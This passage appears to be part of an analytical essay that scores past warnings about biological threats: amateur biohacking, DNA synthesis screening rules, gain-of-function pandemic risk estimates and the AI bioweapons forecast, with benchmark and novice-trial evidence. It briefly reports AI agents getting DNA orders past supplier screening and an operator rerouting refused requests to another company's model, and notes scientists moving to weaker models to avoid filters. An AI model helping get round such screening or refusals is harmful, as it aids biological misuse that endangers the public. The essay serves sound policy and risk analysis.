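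They also describe the three confirmed biological attacks by terrorists as small events meant to cause panic and disruption. That fits the Rajneesh cult, whose members contaminated salad bars in Oregon in 1984 to keep voters away from an election. The description is less plausible for Aum Shinrikyo, which sprayed anthrax bacteria from a roof in Tokyo. That attack was harmless because the cult did it badly, so the lack of harm is little evidence of what its members wanted.

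Jefferson and colleagues chose quotations to illustrate what they had noticed over years of attending meetings in the field. That is a reasonable way to study how people talk about a threat, but it can't show how often experts' warnings were wrong, because cautious statements were less likely to be included.

Others reply that the need for skill declines over time. Copying DNA and inserting genes into bacteria once took specialists, but advanced high school students can now do both. Chris Chyba of Princeton expected the same of virus synthesis as companies automated it and sold it as a service. Customers who can pay a company to do the difficult step don't need to learn it themselves. Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and Scott Mohr went further in 2009, calling synthetic biology a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

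In 2006 Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, and a co-author predicted that the field's tools would eventually become commercial kits and that a "hacker culture" might follow. By 2011 Tucker thought nightmare scenarios about biohackers were probably exaggerated. He found that kits had made some steps easier, but even those steps sometimes still required experience, and the hardest steps came after the DNA arrived. Someone working in hiding would also lack the time and stable conditions to keep trying until a technique worked.

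Tucker also noticed that people had made such promises before. Between 1925 and 1955, agricultural interests said amateur gardeners would soon be breeding new plants with radium, X-rays and chemicals. Professionals produced new roses and orchids this way, but the techniques never reached amateurs. In 2007 the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted genetic engineering kits for gardeners, again giving roses and orchids as examples.

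Tucker concluded that nobody yet knew whether kits and automation would open advanced biology to non-experts or only save experts some time. He wanted researchers to study which techniques become easy and why, instead of trading anecdotes. (Researchers have since run a laboratory trial with novices, designed to measure whether AI helps them.)

His caution has held up well. The skeptics were right about amateurs, at least up to 2014, and the people who issued the warnings were right that professionals would soon be able to rebuild almost any virus. Both could be right because the need for tacit knowledge slows down beginners much more than people who already have it. A trained biologist acting alone is therefore a more plausible threat than a hobbyist, and the FBI thinks such a biologist sent the anthrax letters.

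Some of the exaggeration probably came from the field's own publicity. Carlson and Drew Endy, another founder of synthetic biology, were promoting a technology that would make biology easy, and they also warned about its misuse. The more people believed the promise, the more frightening the warning became. Experts raising money for a technology have a reason to overstate how soon it will work, even when they are sincere about the danger.

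### Screening orders before an attack

Companies that sell DNA took precautions without waiting for this argument to be settled. After the attacks of 2001, Blue Heron, one of the first gene synthesis firms, began testing software that compared orders with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under procedures the industry later adopted, a match goes to a human expert, who checks the customer and the purpose of the order. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the FBI.

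In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and had a short piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. The piece was 78 base pairs out of about 185,000, and he had taken scientific advice to make it harmless. The order showed that at least one supplier would send such DNA to a stranger, but not that a terrorist could make smallpox.

Even earlier, in 2004, Congress made it a crime to synthesize smallpox without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Experts agreed at the time that doing so would be very difficult. Congress was planning ahead, but it defined the virus so broadly that the law arguably covered the smallpox vaccine, and the government's own biosecurity advisers recommended repealing it. In 2010 the government chose voluntary guidance for DNA companies instead, partly because it would be easier to update.

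The guidance stayed voluntary for more than a decade. In 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding, with the first stage due to start in April 2025. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the new policy came out 15 months late, on November 5, 2026, and will take full effect in October 2027.

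Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life science research may buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must check their customers and screen all but very short sequences, using software that a government standards institute has tested. New machines must not run any job that the software has not cleared. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years.

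The rules do not apply to privately funded laboratories or to individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Amateurs, the focus of the original warnings, generally have none either, so the policy does not require them to use a certified supplier. Closing that gap would take an act of Congress. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every company that sells to US customers, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law in an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, but neither the Senate bill nor a similar one in the House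 had passed by mid-November.

Scientists cautiously welcomed the policy, according to the Chinese-language report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that the standards institute would get enough money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped that companies would start screening all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to get dangerous DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules don't cover many desktop machines already in use and that biologists can alter pathogens without buying synthetic DNA. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, deliberate or not.

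Other countries have done less. Britain has voluntary guidance, and New Zealand's bill has stalled. The European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, which Mehta and Hopkins expect it to adopt in 2027. The world has more than 700 known DNA suppliers. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of them have screening that an outsider can identify.

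## Estimates of a pandemic from gain-of-function research

Another group of warnings concerns accidents in the laboratories of professional virologists, who have the skills that amateurs lack. In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus or other infectious agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new species. According to CIDRAP, they do this to predict how viruses might evolve and to help design vaccines. The fear is that an altered virus will infect a laboratory worker and start a pandemic. The capability already exists and an accident needs no hostile actor, so these warnings are almost purely harm forecasts. Unlike the WMD Commission, scientists on both sides showed their calculations.

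### The ferret experiments

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced at a meeting in Malta that he had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Virologists generally regard ferrets as the best animal model of human flu (Doherty and Thomas, 2012, *Dangerous for ferrets*). A team led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo had similar results. H5N1 had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Both teams were looking for genetic changes that help the virus spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for them in wild viruses.

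Fouchier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) asked both teams to delay publication while it considered whether the details could help someone make a weapon. In January 2012 the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

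### Two calculations

The best-known estimate of the danger came from Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked on health security in Baltimore. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, stressed that most research on infectious disease carries little or no risk of a pandemic. Their numbers apply only to making flu strains that are both deadly and easy to catch. For that work, they multiplied three quantities:

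$$\text{expected deaths} = P(\text{infection}) \times P(\text{spread if infected}) \times \text{deaths in a pandemic}$$

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from American reports of four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. This is about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would spread out of control. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new strain would then infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past flu pandemics had, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The world had about 7 billion people when they made the estimate.

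The first two numbers give a 0.01% to 0.12% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. The others give a death toll of 17 million to 1.6 billion if one happens. (The article as first printed had 2 million to 1.4 billion, which doesn't match its own inputs.) Multiplying the chance by the death toll gives an average of roughly 1,700 to 1.9 million deaths per laboratory-year. Almost every laboratory-year would have no deaths, and the average comes entirely from rare pandemics.

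Fouchier replied in January 2015. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he accepted the method but argued that historical averages ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. He started from the same records, counted workers instead of laboratories, and applied one discount after another. His estimate of the chance that a given worker would catch the virus in a given year was:

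$$\frac{1}{70{,}000} \times 0.1 \times 0.35 \times 0.2 \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

The three multipliers stand for better safety measures, vaccination and drug treatment. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so an infection would be expected less than once in a million years. He also cut the chance of onward spread from 5–60% to 0.00025–0.003%. Together these figures imply an escape less than once in 33 billion years. He didn't estimate a death toll himself, but with the highest one that Lipsitch and Inglesby considered, the expected number of deaths would be under 0.05 a year.

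The two estimates of the chance of a pandemic differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table below splits that factor into its parts. The objections are from *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015).

| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Divides the risk by | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| His laboratory has 10 workers, and the average one in the records had 34 | 3.4 | People with access may spend little time inside |
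| None of the recorded infections involved a virus | 4 | Having seen no cases doesn't show that the rate is low |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Many staff in the records already had such protection |
| Drugs after exposure | 5 | Same, and someone must notice the exposure |
| Treated staff give off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic |
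| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and someone must notice the exposure |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | This contradicts the reason for using ferrets |

The first five rows lower the chance of infection about 2,000-fold, and the last three lower the chance of onward spread 20,000-fold. Onward spread therefore accounts for more of the gap between the two estimates, and nearly all of its share comes from two round factors of 100. Fouchier had some clinical data to support the first factor. For the second factor, he reasoned that quarantine would cut a worker's contacts from about 100 people to one or none.

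### Which estimate is more believable

Quarantine only works if someone knows there has been an accident. Suppose that one infection in ten goes unnoticed. (Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a simulation in which the comparable figure was around 5% to 15%.) Nobody would give that worker drugs or tell them to stay at home. Even if the precautions stopped every other infection from spreading, the overall chance of spread would still be a tenth of the original 5–60%, or 0.5–6%. That is 2,000 times Fouchier's figure. Vaccination would reduce the chance somewhat, but by far less than a factor of 2,000.

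Fouchier also multiplied the effects of his safeguards as if they failed independently, though a single mistake can defeat several at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby point to three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which staff took dangerous material out of containment because they thought it was harmless. One sample contained a deadly bird flu that nobody had detected. Sealed cabinets and vaccinated workers in the laboratory that sends out such a sample don't protect people in the laboratory that receives it. A risk of 1 in 33 billion is also so small that the chance that the calculation left something out, such as theft or a mislabeled tube, matters far more than anything it included.

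The point about viruses is also weak. If no infections occur in 2,044 laboratory-years, the highest plausible rate under a standard statistical rule is 3 divided by 2,044, or 0.15% per laboratory-year. This is only slightly lower than the 0.2% that Fouchier was trying to replace.

The estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby also has problems. They extrapolated to flu from laboratory infections with other microbes, and their range for onward spread assumes that an altered virus would move among people about as well as a natural pandemic strain, which nobody could test safely. Fouchier also noted that a decade of similar experiments had produced no recorded laboratory infections, though many laboratories don't routinely test their staff. Their highest death toll depends on the 60% fatality rate for H5N1, which could be too high if mild cases went uncounted. Lipsitch and Inglesby called their figures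 illustrative and invited others to change them. Their range is too wide to help much in setting a budget, but its lower half describes a real laboratory more believably than Fouchier's estimate does.

Their best argument was that if ferrets are a poor guide to people, the altered virus is less dangerous, but the experiment also reveals less about which wild viruses to fear. In their example, a quarter of the ferret strains are dangerous to people. The pandemic risk then falls to a quarter of their estimate, which they still considered very high, and health officials who rely on the results focus on the wrong virus three times out of four. Fouchier thought the experiments were still useful for understanding how flu travels through the air, even if scientists had to check the results before applying them to people.

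Both sides had a stake in the answer. Fouchier disclosed that he did this research for a living, and Lipsitch had already published an argument for safer alternatives. Fouchier first described his virus as one of the most dangerous possible and later as a negligible risk, which is a reason to be wary of both descriptions.

It would take a very long time to learn from the record of pandemics who was right. By 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu altered to spread through the air among mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. If each had a 0.12% chance of starting a pandemic per year, the top of the range from Lipsitch and Inglesby, their combined chance would be 1.7% per year. That is about half the rate of natural flu pandemics, which Fouchier puts at roughly one every 30 years. The chance of ten years without an accidental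 pandemic would still be about 85%, so a decade without one would favor Fouchier by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

Smaller accidents are a better test of the first input. The same study mentions more than 50 documented exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including laboratory-linked outbreaks of SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. A flu virus might not have spread from those laboratories, but accidents in high-containment laboratories clearly happen more often than once in millions of years.

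### Gryphon and the missing accident data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to make an independent assessment, which took eight months and ran to about a thousand pages. Gryphon borrowed methods from handbooks for the nuclear and chemical industries, including fault trees. A fault tree breaks an accident into the smaller failures that would have to occur first, such as a torn glove and a missed alarm, and combines their probabilities. Analysts can use it to estimate the chance of an accident that nobody has yet seen, but they need a probability for each smaller failure, and laboratories had published little about how often their staff make mistakes.

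Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told the NSABB that his team at Gryphon had set out to measure the change in risk when scientists work with an altered strain instead of a natural one. This comparison avoids part of the problem because, if workers drop tubes at the same unknown rate in both cases, the rate cancels when one risk is divided by the other.

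A ratio can't show whether the risk is large. If an altered strain is ten times as dangerous as a natural one, the yearly chance of a pandemic could still be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million. In a talk to the National Academies a month later, Casagrande listed data gaps among the main topics.

Other researchers estimated the absolute risk anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) takes a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in the United States from Gryphon's work. It doubles that figure to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four on the assumption that three-quarters of the research happens elsewhere. The result is a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year, a fiftyfold range that reflects how little anyone knew. Even the low American figure is hundreds of thousands of times Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory, and there are far too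 few laboratories to explain the difference.

Records of laboratory infections may improve. In August 2026 NIH proposed that the institutions it funds report every confirmed or potential laboratory infection. The draft rules would also cover work with natural disease agents, while the existing ones apply only to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The comment period closed in October.

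### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2017 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, and Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, publicly bet $400 on a similar question, with the winnings going to charity. Rees bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than December 31, 2020. Pinker bet against it, relying mainly on the base rate. Past biological attacks by terrorists had killed very few people, and an accidental leak from a Soviet anthrax program had killed 66.

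The bet doesn't show what probability either man had in mind. The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* sets even odds for every bet, so someone betting just to win would take Rees's side only if they thought such a disaster more likely than not. But Rees may have thought $400 a small price for drawing attention to a less likely disaster.

Rees's bet was better worded than most warnings because it specified a number, a deadline and a cause. COVID-19 passed a million deaths during 2020, which met the number and the deadline. Whether Rees won depends on whether the virus came from a laboratory, and no one has proved this either way.

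Many of the earliest known Covid-19 patients had links to the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. NPR's Rachel Carlson reports in *Animal spillover?* (2026) that investigations have centered on those animals, but nobody has identified an infected animal from the market or traced the virus back to a farm. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the same city, studied related bat viruses, and the SARS outbreaks of 2003 and 2004 show that such viruses can escape from labs. But no public evidence shows that the institute had this virus, or a close enough ancestor of it, before the outbreak. Chinese authorities have not released records that might help settle where the virus came from.

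Official opinion has also been divided. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence, while some other American agencies had leaned toward an animal source. *This is Going to Surprise Some People* (Turley, 2026) reports that Ashish Jha, who coordinated President Biden's response to COVID-19, said in the summer of 2026 that he now thinks a leak from the Wuhan institute is the most likely explanation. His change of view is notable because he had previously been skeptical, but it adds no new observations to the debate.

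This makes the forecast hard to score. Suppose a forecaster gave Rees's event a 10% chance. Their Brier score is 0.81 if the virus came from a laboratory and 0.01 if it came from an animal. An evaluator who thinks the two equally likely could average these and get 0.41, but that number depends as much on the evaluator's opinion as on the forecaster's skill. Rees and Pinker could have avoided the problem by naming a body to rule on the cause by a fixed date, or by agreeing to cancel the bet if the cause stayed in dispute. Long Bets requires a winner and a loser, which left little room for the second option.

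A verdict for Rees also wouldn't necessarily support the warnings about gain-of-function research. A scientist could have caught an unaltered bat virus while collecting samples or working with them in a laboratory, which would be a "bioerror" even though no one had made the virus more dangerous.

The Long Now Foundation (2020), which runs the bets, said that it would rule later. In 2021, UnHerd described the bet as expired but unsettled. In The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, wrote that he believed Rees had won but expected Rees to pay. There appears to have been no public ruling almost six years after the deadline.

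### What American officials assumed

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for work that might make flu, SARS or MERS (a related coronavirus disease) more harmful or easier for mammals to catch through the air. The pause may have affected about 18 NIH projects. Officials treated the risk as unknown but potentially serious, and wanted it assessed before they funded more work. The pause didn't cover testing of natural strains unless the testing was likely to make them more dangerous.

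The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing proposals individually, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Reviewers were to assess work that enhanced pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably and cause severe disease in people. The NSABB, which had recommended this approach, considered the risk real but manageable, and concentrated in a small number of experiments. The argument between Lipsitch and Fouchier was still unsettled, but the policy didn't depend on settling it, as long as reviewers could recognize a dangerous proposal.

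In May 2025 President Trump ordered funding agencies to suspend work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research and to write stricter rules. The resulting policy, which the White House issued in July 2026, bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment outright. Its drafters wrote that in some clear cases the potential benefits don't outweigh the risks, and that such research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". One ban covers "mirror life", a kind of microbe nobody has yet made, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural microbes.

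The policy also appears to apply to all pathogens, not only those that could cause a pandemic, so it covers far more than the risk Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated. According to 虎嗅网, about half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly. An accident with it could be serious for the people infected, but it would not spread worldwide like a new flu. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict, depending on how agencies apply it. Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to scare researchers away from infectious disease altogether.

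Agencies had 120 days to publish detailed guidance, and the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. In September the 40 projects were still on hold. The ban still does not cover privately funded laboratories, though officials plan to explore rules for them.

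## Warnings that AI would help people make biological weapons

Gain-of-function research could start a pandemic by accident, but a newer warning is that AI could give experts' skills to people who want to start one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a time frame for this risk when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023.

Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon take knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that this was one of the things preventing attacks. In a six-month study with biosecurity experts, Anthropic had found that AI tools could already fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Amodei then extrapolated to the systems he expected in "2 to 3 years" and saw "a substantial risk"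 that they would "fill in all the missing pieces" and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

### What would make the forecast true

The window for Amodei's forecast ran from July 2025 to July 2026. He specified a capability and a date but no probability, and "substantial risk" could mean 10% or 60%. He forecast a capability, not an attack, so the lack of an attack doesn't show that he was wrong.

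"All the missing pieces" is also ambiguous. On a narrow reading, the pieces are the specialist knowledge that Amodei had just described, and the forecast comes true once an AI system can supply it. On a broad reading, it comes true only if AI enables people to make a weapon who could not have made one before. This condition is much harder to meet, because they also need materials, a laboratory and tacit knowledge. The broad reading fits his words better, since he said that many more people would be able to attack as a result.

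The warning of a substantial risk in two to three years lost its qualifications almost at once. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had read the witnesses' written testimony, said in his opening remarks that several of them had put "the timeline at 2 years" for some of the most severe biological dangers. He added that it might be shorter.

Testing the broad reading directly would be unethical, because it would mean letting untrained people try to make a weapon. The available evidence comes from written tests, the AI companies' own judgments, a laboratory trial with a harmless virus, and records of misuse.

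### Written tests

In April 2025, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems). Its questions cover practical problems in virology experiments and exclude explicitly hazardous material. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that o3 beat 94% of the experts on questions from each expert's own field.

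On the narrow reading, this is good evidence for Amodei's forecast. The result came 21 months after his testimony, before the period he had predicted began. But o3 still got more than half of the questions wrong. If a project depended on five answers this hard, each of which had to be right the first time, and errors were independent, a model with o3's accuracy would get all five right only 1.6% of the time ($0.438^5$). At 90% accuracy, the figure would be 59%. Real projects allow second attempts and involve many easier questions, so neither number estimates anyone's chance of making a virus. They do show that a model can outscore experts and still be an unreliable guide, and that this could change quickly as accuracy rises.

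Models have improved a lot since then. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test tasks are no longer useful for measuring what new models can do. The recent gains were mostly in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have beaten the typical expert at some computer-based work, including designing pieces of DNA and getting orders past DNA companies' screening.

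The same review describes an experiment in which novices did eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI still did worse than the AI models alone, so people lost some of the models' knowledge in asking for it and deciding how to use the answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI developer's account of its new model, cautions that the virology test measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

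### What the companies declared

Anthropic and OpenAI both have policies that define levels of dangerous ability and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third safety level to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because of concerns about biological and chemical weapons. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to the online research report *Bioweapons*. In June, OpenAI said it expected its next generation of models to reach its "high" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help they could not get elsewhere.

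These were mostly precautions, not findings that AI could help a novice make a weapon, which would nearly settle the question in Amodei's favor. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 was past the threshold, but that it had not established this. OpenAI's June statement was a forecast. When the company applied the "high" level to its ChatGPT agent in July, it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says of the company's own safeguards that tests had given "only ambiguous evidence" and that the company had acted "out of an abundance of caution".

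The evidence became somewhat stronger in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report of the model's test results, describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those who had the model's help scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully viable. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as reaching the company's lower threshold, for known types of weapon. In November, the company judged that its strongest new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

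A precaution is reasonable even when the danger is fairly unlikely, so these declarations show only that the companies did not think the chance was negligible. Anthropic's decisions also don't independently support the forecast, because Amodei runs the company. Anthropic has reasons to exaggerate the danger (a dangerous model sounds powerful) and reasons to play it down (safeguards cost money and annoy customers), and it's hard to tell which matter more.

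### A trial with 153 novices

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They cited examples of what models had told users. But such guidance is dangerous only if users can follow it. The best evidence on whether they can comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, at the start of Amodei's window.

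Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except access to AI, so a difference in success rates too large to be luck would be uplift, the amount by which a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task.

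The novices had eight weeks of four-hour weekday sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Three of their five tasks were the core of the process for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial is not known to cause disease. The organizers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The graders didn't know which group each sample came from.

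Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because there were so few, the trial was poor at measuring how much AI changes a novice's chances. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial is better evidence that success was rare. If 27% of such novices could finish the core tasks with AI, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million. So the AI models of mid-2025 did not enable large numbers of novices to do this work within eight weeks, but they may still have helped a little.

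Several results suggest that AI gave modest help. In growing human cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports 16 of 17.) Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

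The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The organizers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But an attacker could study at home and work for longer than eight weeks, which the trial's rules did not allow. An attacker also might not be a novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. No public laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists.

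### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Many people took the result as proof that the need for tacit knowledge still keeps novices from making biological weapons. Some of the novices' own opinions fit this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. The AI group's confidence in AI fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

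A later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, makes this explanation less convincing. Working with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organization RAND, they read the novices' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models, concentrating on the task of joining pieces of DNA. Before doing any work by hand, a novice had to choose the right pieces from a set and the right method for joining them. Both problems can be solved at a computer, so AI should have been good at them.

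In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for this task and 12 finished it. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt, and four more used a method that could not have worked. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original records had made it appear that nearly everyone failed at the bench, because 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials. But many of those 56 had also requested wrong ones, and then used them. The AI models had often given incorrect advice at this stage.

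If all 60 had started with a workable plan and had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, much of the failure came from mistakes that better models could avoid, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of them. They also found that the older models did much worse on badly written questions, which novices tend to ask.

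In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio go further, arguing that the simplest ways to misuse biology take only basic laboratory skills, so nobody should rely on inexperience for protection. The trial gives this argument some support, since five of the 76 people who had no AI and no teacher still completed the core tasks in eight weeks. That share is small, but larger than many skeptics of amateur biology would have expected. It also means that some of the danger exists without AI.

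### Known misuse

Bergen's history of terrorist attempts includes no biological attack that killed many people, with or without AI. The best public evidence of attempted misuse comes from Anthropic, which investigates suspicious accounts. Its September 2026 report describes five biological cases, all involving professional scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

In one case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, at a military research institute. The request had come through a service that gave dozens of researchers hidden access to American AI models. The service's operator later built a way to reroute requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. In another case, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning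 research on bird flu in mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models had led the scientist to use weaker ones, and Anthropic thinks they helped mainly with clerical work. The other three cases involved relatives of the smallpox virus, animal venoms and toxins.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. Gregory Koblentz, an outside biodefense scholar, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that nobody could determine from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons program. He said the secrecy might suggest a connection, but scientists in those countries might also have wanted the best tools for their careers.

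Amodei warned about "many more actors", which implies people who could not have done such work before, but the five cases involve scientists who already worked in the field. This is weak evidence against his forecast, because Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models. A novice who expected to be blocked could have used another company's model, or run one on a private computer, where nobody would be monitoring it. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common misuse is.

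### How the testimony looks now

Amodei was right, or close to it, on the narrow reading. AI systems could answer many hard virology questions better than specialists by the start of his window, and they kept improving during it. The broad reading is doubtful. At the start of the window, AI did not enable many novices to do even the core laboratory work. Models were considerably better by July 2026, when the window closed, but there appears to be no completed laboratory trial with models from that year. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes a small planning trial that found no material uplift, and laboratory trials that were still under way.

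Suppose later trials show that the broad capability had not arrived by July 2026. If "substantial risk" meant 30%, and a skeptic had said 3%, the outcome would favor the skeptic by a likelihood ratio of $0.97/0.70$, or about 1.4. Amodei gave no number in his testimony, so nobody can calculate this ratio with confidence. He could have made his forecast far more useful by naming a test, such as the share of novices who would complete a given set of laboratory tasks with AI by a given date.

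### Two sets of forecasts that missed in opposite directions

Other people did forecast tests like these. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presents forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The experts' median forecast was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

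Most of the participants expected that AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most of the experts were therefore wrong by five years or more about a question central to their own field.

The early result probably means partly that AI is more capable than the experts thought and partly that the test is a weaker sign of danger than they thought, so it doesn't establish that the yearly risk is now 1.5%. The institute began its next survey after o3's result was public. It asked a different group, which again included biosecurity experts, about a slightly broader event, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was again 0.3%. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but nothing suggests that forecasters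 as a whole raised their estimates fivefold once the condition was met.

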